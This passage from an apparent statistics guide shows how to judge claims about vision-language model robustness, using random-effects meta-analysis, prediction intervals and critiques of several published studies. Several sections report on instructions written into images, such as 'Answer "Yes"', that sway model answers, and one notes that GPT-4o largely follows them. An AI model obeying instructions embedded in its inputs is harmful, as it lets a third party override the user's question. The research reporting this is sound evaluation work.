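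This result shows that the effects differ between datasets, but not by how much, because the statistic would roughly double with twice as many items and the same percentages. The percentages themselves show how large the differences are. Here is the average share of answers that matched the most common one, for four of the seven categories.

| Change to the prompt | Items with a correct answer | Opinion items | Gap (points) |
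|---|---|---|---|
| Option order | 48.5% | 32.8% | 15.7 |
| Layout | 87.3% | 74.3% | 13.0 |
| Paraphrase | 93.8% | 88.8% | 5.0 |
| Near-synonyms | 93.8% | 93.3% | 0.5 |

The gap between the two types of dataset is large when the options change order and negligible when near-synonyms replace some words. These figures measure consistency, so they cannot be compared with drops in accuracy.

Whether an interaction appears can also depend on the scale. Regressions for yes-or-no outcomes usually work with odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. If blur lowers accuracy from 95% to 90% on one source and from 60% to 41.5% on another, the odds fall by the same factor on both. An analysis of odds would show no interaction, although the drops are 5 and 18.5 percentage points. Researchers who report drops in percentage points should test the interaction on that scale.

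The test applies only to these six datasets, and its p-value is tiny because they contain many items. Kamal and colleagues also found a highly significant difference between the two types of dataset (chi-squared 256.0 with one degree of freedom), but there are only three datasets of each type. Even if all three datasets with correct answers had been more consistent than all three opinion datasets, such a complete separation would occur by chance one time in ten, because 2 of the 20 ways to divide six datasets into two labelled groups of three produce it. The evidence that opinion datasets in general are less stable is therefore much weaker than the p-value suggests.

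In *FLIP*, Juanico and Atienza (2026) provide a vision-language example, although they altered the model's internal state rather than its input. Just before Qwen3-VL-4B chose each output token, they raised every final-layer value below a chosen floor to that floor. They measured how this changed the share of labelled objects that the model located, using 7,056 queries about MSCOCO photographs. They clustered the standard errors by image and gave separate estimates for queries about up to three objects and queries about more than three.

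The first three columns below come from their results, in percentage points. The last two are calculated from those results, assuming that the groups are independent. This is only roughly true, because one photograph can supply queries to both groups.

| Floor | Change, up to 3 objects | Change, more than 3 | Difference | Standard error of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | +4.1 | +2.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
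| 0.0 | +6.1 | +5.0 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | +3.2 | −0.7 | 3.9 | 0.7 |
| 1.0 | −57.4 | −29.9 | −27.4 | 1.1 |

Juanico and Atienza report a p-value for each group but no test of the difference between groups. By a rough calculation, the difference is clear at a floor of 0.5 but could be due to chance at 0.0. A team that tested only a floor of 0.0 might have concluded that the number of objects hardly matters.

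The overall gain at 0.5 was 2.6 points, all of it from queries about up to three objects. The published estimates imply that these made up about 85% of all queries. If queries about more than three objects had been equally common, the overall gain would have been 1.3 points.

### A random-effects analysis of six sources

Neither clustering by image nor testing for an interaction shows what to expect from a new source. A random-effects analysis addresses this by treating the tested sources as a sample from a population of sources. Nagashima, Noma and Furukawa (2019), in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis*, set out the standard model, which medical researchers use to combine studies. Applied to drops in accuracy, it is

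measured drop on a source = *μ* + source's deviation + sampling error

Here *μ* is the average drop in the population. The deviations have standard deviation *τ* (tau), which measures how much the true drop varies from source to source.

Suppose the measured drops on six sources, A to F, are 12, 2, 1, 3, 0 and 2 points, each with a standard error of 1.2. Their mean is 3.3 points. If the claim concerns only these six sources, the standard error of the mean is 1.2/√6 = 0.49, and the 95% interval is 2.4 to 4.3. Statisticians call this the fixed-effect interval.

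The next step is to check whether the drops vary more than sampling error would explain. Their squared distances from the mean add up to 95.3. Dividing by the sampling variance, 1.2² = 1.44, gives a statistic called *Q*, which is 66.2 here. If the true drop were the same on every source, *Q* would average 5, one less than the number of sources. The share of the variation that sampling error does not explain is

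*I*² = (*Q* − 5)/*Q* = 61.2/66.2 ≈ 92%

The variance of the six drops is 95.3/5 = 19.1. Subtracting the sampling variance of 1.44 leaves *τ*² = 17.6, so *τ* is about 4.2 points. This shortcut works because all six standard errors are equal. When they differ, software estimates *τ* and weights the sources accordingly.

An interval for the population average has to account for this variation. The Hartung–Knapp method calculates the standard error from the observed spread, which gives √(95.3/(6 × 5)) = 1.78 points. It then uses a multiplier of 2.57 instead of 1.96, because six sources give only a rough estimate of the spread. The interval is −1.2 to 7.9 points, so the data do not show that the average drop across sources of this kind is above zero.

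A prediction interval gives the range in which the true drop on one new source should lie. It combines the variation between sources with the uncertainty about the average:

prediction interval = mean ± multiplier × √(*τ*² + standard error²)

The multiplier conventionally comes from the *t* distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of sources minus two. With six sources, there are four degrees of freedom and the multiplier is 2.78, so the margin is 2.78 × √(17.6 + 3.2) = 12.7 points.

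| What the interval is for | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|
| Average drop on these six sources | 2.4 to 4.3 |
| Average drop over a population of such sources | −1.2 to 7.9 |
| True drop on one new source | −9.3 to 16.0 |

More items per source would barely change the lower two rows. Even with unlimited items, the standard error of the population average would fall only from 1.78 to about 1.71 points. Adding sources would narrow the interval for the average more. With 20 sources and the same mean and spread, it would run from 1.3 to 5.4, which excludes zero. The prediction interval would still run from about −5.7 to 12.4, because the true drop varies by source.

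Clustering by source in Miller's formula gives a standard error of 1.63 points here. With the usual multiplier of 1.96, the interval is 0.1 to 6.5 points, which just excludes zero, but it is unreliable because that multiplier assumes many clusters and six are too few.

### Leaving out one source at a time

The average of 3.3 points also doesn't describe any of the six sources well. Recomputing the results with each source removed in turn shows why.

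| Source removed | Its drop | Mean of the other five | Hartung–Knapp interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 1.6 | 0.2 to 3.0 |
| B | 2 | 3.6 | −2.4 to 9.6 |
| C | 1 | 3.8 | −2.1 to 9.7 |
| D | 3 | 3.4 | −2.7 to 9.5 |
| E | 0 | 4.0 | −1.6 to 9.6 |
| F | 2 | 3.6 | −2.4 to 9.6 |

Removing source A halves the mean drop, while removing any other source changes it by at most 0.7 points. Without A, the interval excludes zero even though the mean drop is smaller, because the remaining drops are similar. Their variance is 1.3, less than the 1.44 expected from sampling error alone, so the estimate of *τ* is zero.

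The results show that a single source accounts for most of the average and nearly all the variation. They don't prove that the five sources share the same true drop, because five measurements with a standard error of 1.2 would be compatible with a *τ* of up to about 3 points. They also don't justify deleting source A, which may most resemble the questions users will ask.

Source A would influence a pooled result even more if it also supplied most of the items. If A had supplied 60% of them and the others 8% each, the item-weighted drop would have been 0.6 × 12 + 0.08 × 8 = 7.8 points. Five of the six sources have drops of 3 points or less, so 7.8 would be a poor estimate of the drop on a new source.

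Conventional prediction intervals are least reliable when the variation appears small. Nagashima and colleagues simulated collections of 3 to 25 studies and counted how often a 95% prediction interval contained the true effect in a new study. Intervals that use the Hartung–Knapp standard error, like the one above, contained it only 86.0% to 93.3% of the time when the true variation was smallest, because the formula treats the estimated *τ* as the true value. Without source A, for example, the formula would give an interval of roughly 0 to 3.2 points, which is probably too narrow.

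Nagashima and colleagues propose a method that draws many plausible values of *τ* and combines the resulting predictions. The coverage of its prediction intervals stayed close to 95% in nearly all of their simulations. For 14 studies of people with eating disorders, the method widened the interval from (0.05, 0.67) to (−0.13, 0.85), so that it included zero.

### Ten emotion datasets

Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, say that a result holds on their datasets if the average difference over the test sets is significant. They call it generalisable to new datasets only if the difference is also significant in a random-effects analysis. Their study uses text and compares systems instead of perturbing inputs, but the same rule would work for drops in accuracy.

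The task was to label social-media posts as joy, sadness, anger or fear. Jev receives a question with a fixed list of answers and returns a probability for each. The team gave it no training examples and compared it with two smaller models, tabularisai and XLM-EMO, which the team had trained on a different emotion dataset from the test set. Scores are F1 averaged over the four emotions, and differences are given in points.

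| Jev compared with | Test sets | Average lead | Random-effects p-value | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tabularisai | 10 | 15.5 | below 0.001 | −1 to 32 |
| XLM-EMO | 8 | 8.3 | 0.085 | −13 to 29 |

Jev's lead over XLM-EMO was significant on the datasets tested, with an interval of 6.3 to 10.2 points, but Piccolo and colleagues do not call it generalisable. It narrowly missed their standard, with a p-value of 0.085 after correction for ten comparisons. The pattern of corrected values implies that the p-value was below 0.05 before the correction. The prediction interval leaves much more doubt, since it allows for Jev doing 13 points worse on a new dataset.

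The published scores for Jev and XLM-EMO allow a leave-one-source-out check. Jev led by 25.7 points on BRIGHTER, a set of German Reddit posts, while its margin on the other seven test sets ranged from −0.8 to 14.3 points. Leaving out BRIGHTER would reduce Jev's average lead from 8.3 points to 5.9.

Jev's lead over tabularisai counts as generalisable even though its prediction interval also includes zero, because "generalisable" refers to the average over a population of datasets. For a single new dataset, the prediction interval is the relevant measure, and it suggests that Jev would very probably do better but might not.

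An average close to zero can also hide large differences between datasets. When Piccolo and colleagues trained tabularisai on the dataset used for testing, Jev trailed it by only 0.9 points on average. But Jev was 13 points ahead on BRIGHTER and 18 behind on GoEmotions, a collection of English Reddit posts. *I*² was 97%, and the prediction interval ran from −22 to 20. Weighting the test sets by their number of texts put tabularisai significantly ahead, in part because GoEmotions and BRIGHTER supply 47% of the texts.

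The ten datasets may not be independent, because they come from only seven collections, three of which appear twice in different languages. When the researchers removed Universal Joy, in which fear is almost absent, they sensibly removed its German and French parts together. This brought Jev roughly level with tabularisai but left *I*² at 98%, so Universal Joy did not cause the variation. The researchers also added the random-effects analysis after seeing their first results, which makes it a weaker test than one planned in advance.

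### When the datasets are few and not a random sample

The random-effects model assumes that the tested sources are a random sample from some population, which is hard to defend for benchmarks. Researchers choose benchmarks that are well known and easy to download and score. Many benchmarks also share images. MSCOCO is the source of photographs for POPE, for the test set in *FLIP*, and for one of the datasets in a study discussed below.

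If the tested sources resemble one another more than they resemble the sources a user will meet, the estimate of *τ* will be too small and the prediction interval too narrow. The formula can't correct for this, because the data contain no information about the missing kinds of source. The interval is therefore safer to read as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty. For example, even a narrow interval from six sets of everyday photographs gives little reason for confidence that the effect holds for images of medicine labels.

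The number of sources is also often too small. The conventional prediction interval needs at least three sources, and with three the multiplier is 12.7, which usually makes the interval too wide to be useful. VLM-RobustBench has only two benchmarks, so this interval can't be calculated for it.

The test of misleading text described earlier had four sources, with average accuracy drops of 28.6, 30.9, 17.8 and 14.1 points over ten models. If we ignore sampling error, the mean drop is 22.9 points and the Hartung–Knapp interval is about 10 to 36, but the prediction interval is about −16 to 62. Its lower limit would mean that false text raised average accuracy by 16 points on a new source, which is hard to believe. The prediction interval is so wide because four sources are too few to estimate the spread precisely, and because the statistical model assumes a normal distribution, which allows for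 large negative drops.

These are good reasons not to rely on a prediction interval alone, but they do not justify using the fixed-effect interval for a general claim. That would assume that the drop on a new source equals the average drop on the old ones. The random-effects calculation at least shows how little a few sources can support.

In *MYOPIA*, Mesabah, Elmansoury and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models classify images better by answering a sequence of questions, arranged as a decision tree, than by choosing a label directly. They used four datasets: traffic signs, handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and MSCOCO. Because the effect might not hold beyond these datasets, they reported each source and limited their conclusions. They also calculated standard errors clustered by dataset, but treated them only as a secondary check because four clusters are too few for reliable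 estimates.

Across all four trees together, questions deeper in the tree had slightly higher accuracy, with a correlation of +0.18. Within individual trees, the correlation was +0.56 for traffic signs but −0.40, −0.12 and −0.08 for the other three, a pattern related to Simpson's paradox. Mesabah and colleagues concluded that the overall figure probably reflected differences between the trees. They also found that questions which split the remaining labels more evenly tended to have lower accuracy, but limited this conclusion to the four trees they tested.

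Their main result was that choosing a label directly beat the decision tree for all three models on all four datasets, by 3.9 to 65.1 points. This is persuasive evidence for the datasets tested, but it is weaker evidence about new ones than twelve independent wins would be, because the three models share the same four datasets. If either method were equally likely to win on any dataset, all four would favour the same method 12.5% of the time. The probability of all datasets agreeing falls below 5% only with six or more datasets.

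Leave-one-source-out analysis can't reveal a weakness that appears only on untested kinds of sources, and it can miss the combined influence of two related sources. If sources A and B both had drops of 12 points and the other four averaged 1.5, the overall mean would be 5.0. Removing A or B alone would lower it to 3.6, but removing both would lower it to 1.5. Sources that share images or come from the same collection should therefore be removed together as well as one at a time.

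For the six invented sources, a team can justifiably claim that blur lowered accuracy by 12 points on source A and by 0 to 3 points on the other five. Small text may explain the difference if A is the only source that has it, but A probably differs from the others in other ways too. Piccolo and colleagues noticed that training on the target dataset helped more when that dataset was larger. They treated this as a hypothesis for later work because they had at most ten datasets and size varied along with other properties. A team that suspects small text should likewise test it on several new sources, some with small text and some without, because the results that led to the explanation cannot also confirm it.

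## Judging a published claim that a model is vulnerable

Before accepting a claim that a type of model is vulnerable, a reader can check which mix of test items the claim is based on and whether the results are reported separately by source and question type. Separate results let the reader see whether the effect keeps the same direction and size across these groups, and so how general the claim can be. Four recent papers on vision-language models report enough detail to do this, at least in part.

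### Cropping the picture before answering

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile*, studied visual chain-of-thought, in which a model first predicts which part of the picture matters, then crops that part out and answers from the crop and the full picture together. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and VisCoT-7B with and without the cropping step. They applied eight natural corruptions and four adversarial attacks to images from four sources, for a total of 96 settings. The sources were CUB (photographs of birds), SROIE (scanned receipts), DocVQA (scanned documents) and TextCaps (photographs that contain text).

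They measure the relative drop, which is the drop in accuracy divided by clean accuracy. They report that it was larger with cropping in 70 of the 96 settings, including all those on TextCaps, and that it averaged 26.3% with cropping and 18.6% without. A recount from the printed results gives a slightly weaker pattern, with a larger drop under cropping in 64 of the 96 settings, including 22 of the 24 on TextCaps, and averages of 26.3% with cropping and 20.1% without. The table breaks these results down by source.

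| Source | Relative drop, no cropping | Relative drop, cropping | Settings where cropping loses more | Drop in points, no cropping | Drop in points, cropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | −2.3% | 9.2% | 19 of 24 | −3.0 | 7.0 |
| SROIE | 36.2% | 39.7% | 11 of 24 | 3.5 | 12.3 |
| DocVQA | 27.0% | 25.4% | 12 of 24 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| TextCaps | 19.3% | 30.9% | 22 of 24 | 10.3 | 19.9 |

Leaving out TextCaps reduces the gap in relative drop from 6.2 points to 4.5, but CUB contributes as much to the gap as TextCaps does. Leaving out both reduces it to 1.0 point, and cropping has the larger drop in only 23 of the 48 remaining settings. On DocVQA, the gap is small and in the opposite direction.

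The SROIE gap is also unreliable. For LLaVA-1.5 with cropping under zoom blur, the paper reports a relative drop of 90.9%, which implies an accuracy of 3%, but its accuracy table gives 30%. If 30% is right, the SROIE gap shrinks from 3.5 points to 0.1. Without cropping, LLaVA-1.5 answers only 9% of the clean receipt questions correctly, so small changes in accuracy produce large relative changes. Its accuracy rose to 17% when the image was warped, which counts as a relative drop of −88.9%.

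Measured in percentage points, accuracy drops more with cropping on all four sources. This is partly because accuracy starts higher with cropping. On SROIE, cropping raises clean accuracy from about 10% to 34%. Whether the claim covers scanned documents therefore depends on whether the drop is measured in percentage points or relative to clean accuracy. The relative drop is a better measure of fragility, but on SROIE it is too unstable to show whether the claim holds.

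Cropping still gave higher accuracy under perturbation in 79 of the 96 settings. It was ahead in 66 of the 72 settings outside TextCaps but only 13 of the 24 on TextCaps, where the extra fragility is clearest. Someone choosing a method for damaged receipts would do better with cropping, regardless of its relative drop in accuracy.

Xu and colleagues' results support the claim that cropping made these two models lose a larger share of their correct answers on bird photographs and on photographs containing text. The results are weak evidence about vision-language models in general. A prediction interval calculated from the four gaps would run from about −25 to 37 points, and the results are not broken down by question type. The number of items may also be small, since every CUB accuracy is an even percentage, as it would be with 50 items. With that many items, a single answer changes accuracy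 by 2 points.

### Distracting details in the picture

In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B with five versions of it that other teams had trained to reason at length, and Qwen3-VL-8B with its "thinking" version. They claim that the reasoning models are about as robust as their base models under ordinary image corruption, but less robust when the picture contains a true but irrelevant detail, such as an extra angle marked on a geometry diagram.

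The corruption result rests on 14,956 items from eight benchmarks, with separate results for each. On average, the five tuned versions of Qwen2.5-VL kept 83% to 86% of their clean accuracy, compared with 86% for the base model. On seven of the benchmarks, each version stayed within 5 points of the base model, apart from one version under one of the three prompts used for MathVista. The gaps reach 8 points on MathVision, a set of competition maths problems, but with 304 difficult items that amounts to about seven answers. The similarity clearly doesn't come from one benchmark. (These comparisons use the published accuracies, because the last seven columns in the paper's table of ratios appear to be under the wrong headings.)

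Sun and colleagues also report that base and reasoning models have very similar profiles across benchmarks, with a mean correlation of 0.978 for the Qwen2.5 family and 0.996 for Qwen3. Correlation measures how similar the shapes of two profiles are, so it can be high even when their levels differ. The thinking version of Qwen3-VL kept a smaller share of its accuracy than the base model on seven of the eight benchmarks and the same share on the eighth, yet the correlation is nearly perfect.

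The distraction result has much less support of this kind. It comes from 506 items from MathVision, MathVista and MMMU, and the paper reports only the combined result. The base Qwen2.5-VL model lost 6.3 points, and its tuned versions lost 8.1 to 12.8. Qwen3-VL lost 1.2 points, and its thinking version lost 4.0.

The team tested whether the results differed only because the 506 items differ from those in the corruption test, by running ordinary corruption on the same 506 items. The reasoning models kept 1.3 points more of their accuracy than the base models on average, whereas under distraction they kept 5.0 points less. The mix of items therefore cannot explain why the two perturbations gave different results. But the check doesn't show that distraction has the same effect on each source. The pooled figures could be the same even if all the extra loss came from geometry diagrams.

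The base Qwen2.5-VL model also scored unusually high on the 506 items. It got 80.0% of them right before any distraction, but only 25% on MathVision, 53% on MMMU and at most 71% on MathVista. Overall accuracy on a mix of these test sets can't exceed the highest of the three accuracies, so a random sample from them should not average 80%. Either the items that passed the team's checks were easier than most, or the prompts and scoring were more lenient.

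All six reasoning models lost more accuracy under distraction than their base models, but five of the six comparisons share one base model. If that model's loss on these items was small by chance, all five gaps are too large. For the Qwen3-VL pair, the gap of 2.8 points is about 14 answers, and a gap of the same size appears under ordinary corruption when the eight benchmarks are pooled by item. The evidence for a separate weakness to distraction therefore comes mainly from versions of one model, tested on maths and exam questions.

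### Headline figures from one small model

Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, tested whether mild changes to a picture alter a model's answer or its internal state. They shifted, cropped, scaled and rotated images, and wrote text such as "Answer is B" on them. Three of their figures stand out:

- At least one change altered the answer for 37.6% of images.
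- The written instruction altered 19.2% of answers.
- The instruction moved the model's internal representation 78% as far, on average, as swapping in an unrelated picture would.

All three come from testing Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model, on SEEDBench, a multiple-choice benchmark of questions about photographs and scenes. The paper's appendix has results for other models and for MMMU. Here are the percentages of images for which at least one change altered the answer.

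| Model | SEEDBench | MMMU |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 37.6 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 47.6 | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 39.7 | 61.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 19.9 | 24.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 25.5 | 33.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 47.1 | 44.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 67.1 | 54.0 |

The instability appears everywhere, but its size varies more than threefold on SEEDBench alone. The Qwen and LLaVA models are less stable on MMMU than on SEEDBench, while Gemma is more stable on MMMU. Wani and colleagues also conclude that robustness does not improve with scale. The smallest model in each family is the most stable on both benchmarks, but Qwen3-VL-8B is more stable than the 4B version on both, so it is safer to say that a larger model is not reliably more stable.

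The Gemma rows deserve less weight. The published counts of right and wrong answers imply that Gemma-3-4B got 23% of the clean SEEDBench items right, but the summary table gives 47%. On MMMU, the counts imply that both Gemma models got about 25% right, roughly the accuracy expected from guessing among four options.

The 78% figure for internal movement generalises worst. The same measure is about 18% for Gemma-3-4B on SEEDBench and 21% for Gemma-3-12B. In Gemma-3-4B, rotating the picture moved the representation slightly further than the written instruction did, although Wani and colleagues describe the order of the perturbations as consistent across model families. The 78% also comes from answers that the model worded freely, and they rely more on their other measurements because a change of wording can alter this one.

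On POPE, rotation changed the most answers, ahead of the written instruction. The perturbations corrected some false reports of objects, but the written instruction and cropping also introduced new ones. A claim that mild changes reduce hallucination would therefore be too broad, even for this benchmark.

An altered answer has also not necessarily gone from right to wrong, so the 37.6% figure is not a fall in accuracy. On SEEDBench, the written instruction turned 685 of Qwen3-VL-2B's answers from right to wrong and 881 from wrong to right, so accuracy rose by 1.9 points. This happened because the instruction never named the option the model had already chosen, so it could name the correct option only when the model had been wrong. In the paper's count for all the main perturbations, 2,821 of 83,783 answers went from right to wrong and 2,690 from wrong to right, which lowered accuracy by 0.2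 points.

### How stability varies by benchmark and question type

Wani and colleagues left a breakdown by question type for later work. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) provide one for a similar set of changes in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*. They give each model the original picture and 27 altered versions, then compute the entropy of its 28 answers. GQA-OOD does the same for correct answers, but divides the entropy by log *d*. Rosenfeld and colleagues call an item stable if all the answers agree, which makes the entropy zero, and unstable otherwise. An item with one odd answer (entropy 0.15, using natural logarithms) is therefore labelled the same as an item whose answers split evenly between two options (0.69).

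The share of unstable items, meaning those where at least one altered version changes the answer, depends on how many versions the team tried. On NaturalBench, a set of deliberately tricky questions about ordinary photographs, scaling the image changed 8% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers. Each item had only one scaled version, so 8% of items were unstable. Shifting the image sideways changed 6% of answers, but each item had eight shifted versions, and 17% of items were unstable. Papers that use different numbers of versions are hard to compare on this measure. The share of altered versions that change the answer, which Rosenfeld and colleagues also report, avoids this problem.

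The table shows the percentage of items affected at least once for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on four benchmarks.

| Change | NaturalBench | DocVQA | SEEDBench | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways shift | 17 | 17 | 21 | 25 |
| Rotation by 30° | 17 | 26 | 14 | 23 |
| Text written on the image | 25 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Any of the 27 | 36 | 37 | 34 | 38 |

The bottom row varies little across benchmarks, and a prediction interval based on it would run from about 28% to 44%. The claim that mild changes alter this model's answer on roughly a third of items therefore does not depend on one benchmark. The effects of individual changes are less consistent. Written text affects three times as many items on NaturalBench as on DocVQA, while rotation has its largest effect on the two benchmarks that require reading.

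Answer format probably explains some of the variation. The text on the images was mostly an instruction such as 'Answer "Yes"'. On NaturalBench's yes/no questions, that instruction raised accuracy from 73% to 81% when the correct answer was "yes" and lowered it from 81% to 71% when it was "no". It changed accuracy by at most one percentage point on questions with options A and B, where "yes" is not a possible answer. A benchmark without yes/no questions could therefore make a model look resistant to such instructions only because they don't fit the benchmark's answer format.

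On SEEDBench, the team also separated nine question types. A sideways shift affected 31% of counting questions but 14% of questions about the overall scene. Written text affected 58% of questions that required reading and between 12% and 18% of questions of each other type. The average effect of written text is 20% if the nine types are weighted equally but 16% across all SEEDBench items, presumably because few items require reading. Both averages are far below the 58% for reading questions, which is the relevant figure for a company whose users photograph labels.

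The share of unstable items also varies by model. On NaturalBench, it ranged from 23% to 52% for five open models and was 93% for GPT-4o on the first 560 images. For GPT-4o, text written in the images affected 92% of items by itself, while sideways shifts affected 19%, about the same as for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The 93% is therefore mainly evidence that GPT-4o followed instructions written in images, and is weak evidence about its response to geometric changes.

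### The table a paper should print

Most of these checks need only one table. The example below uses Sun and colleagues' results for Qwen3-VL-8B and its thinking version under ordinary corruption. The MathVista figures are for the prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracies are percentages and drops are in percentage points.

| Source | Question type | Answer format | Items | Clean, base | Drop, base | Clean, thinking | Drop, thinking |
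|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | charts | open-ended | 2,500 | 79.9 | 25.9 | 86.6 | 32.3 |
| HallusionBench | illusions and false premises | yes/no | 951 | 73.4 | 3.9 | 73.1 | 4.8 |
| InfoVQA | infographics | open-ended | 2,801 | 83.0 | 12.8 | 87.4 | 15.7 |
| MMMU | exam questions | mostly multiple choice | 900 | 56.6 | 1.1 | 70.7 | 3.7 |
| MMStar | mixed, image needed | multiple choice | 1,500 | 64.1 | 6.3 | 73.5 | 9.2 |
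| TextVQA | text in photographs | open-ended | 5,000 | 92.3 | 16.2 | 88.5 | 17.5 |
| MathVision | competition maths | mixed | 304 | 63.5 | 1.6 | 62.8 | 1.6 |
| MathVista | maths with figures | mixed | 1,000 | 77.0 | 9.4 | 80.2 | 12.4 |
| All, weighted by item | | | 14,956 | 80.7 | 13.7 | 83.3 | 16.5 |
| All, sources equal | | | 14,956 | 73.7 | 9.6 | 77.8 | 12.2 |

In this table, the thinking version loses at least as much on every source, so no choice of weights would reverse the order. The weights do affect the size of the overall drop, because the drops on individual sources range from about 1 point to 32. Weighting by item gives a higher figure than weighting sources equally because TextVQA and ChartQA supply half of the items and have the largest drops.

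A complete table would have three more columns for each model: the blind baseline, the number of answers that went from right to wrong, and the number that went from wrong to right. Sun and colleagues included a blank image among their 20 corruptions, but their results by benchmark combine it with the others. The two counts determine the margin of error. If corruption changed 12% of the outcomes on MathVision, for instance, the drop of 1.6 points would have a margin of about 4 points. If a source contains several question types, each type needs its own row.

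### When only a pooled figure is available

Many papers print one drop for the whole test set. If they also give the share of each stratum, a reader can work out limits for the drops within the strata. Rearranging the pooled-drop formula gives

drop in stratum = (pooled drop − (1 − share) × average drop elsewhere) / share

If the perturbation did not raise accuracy in the rest of the test set, the average drop elsewhere is at least zero, and so

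drop in stratum ≤ pooled drop / share

In the invented test set, 80% of items test object presence, 20% test text, and the pooled drop is 9.2 points. If accuracy rises on neither type, the drop can be at most 9.2/0.8 = 11.5 points on object presence and 9.2/0.2 = 46 points on text. The true drops were 4 and 30. A pooled figure thus limits the possible drop fairly tightly for large strata and hardly at all for small ones. The assumption that accuracy never rises may not hold, because it sometimes does under a perturbation, as it did on CUB without cropping.

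Other published numbers can narrow the range. If the visual gain on text items is 35 points, blur is unlikely to lower accuracy on those items by much more than 35 points. The drop on object presence must then be at least about (9.2 − 0.2 × 35)/0.8 = 2.75 points.

By the same reasoning, a pooled figure may be a poor guide to a different use. For the medicine-label product, where 90% of questions are text questions, a text drop of between 0 and 46 points means an overall drop of between 1.2 and 41.4 points. A buyer could not tell from the published 9.2 whether the product was safe. If the published evaluation also omits each stratum's share of the questions, a reader can conclude only that at least one stratum lost 9.2 points or more and at least one lost 9.2 or less.

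The better course is to ask the researchers for their item-level results. The audit spreadsheet is enough if they add an identifier for each image and the model's replies to the clean, perturbed and blind versions. They already have most of these replies, because they needed them to calculate the pooled figure. If they can't share them, the claim should be only that blur lowered this model's accuracy by 9.2 points on this mix of questions.
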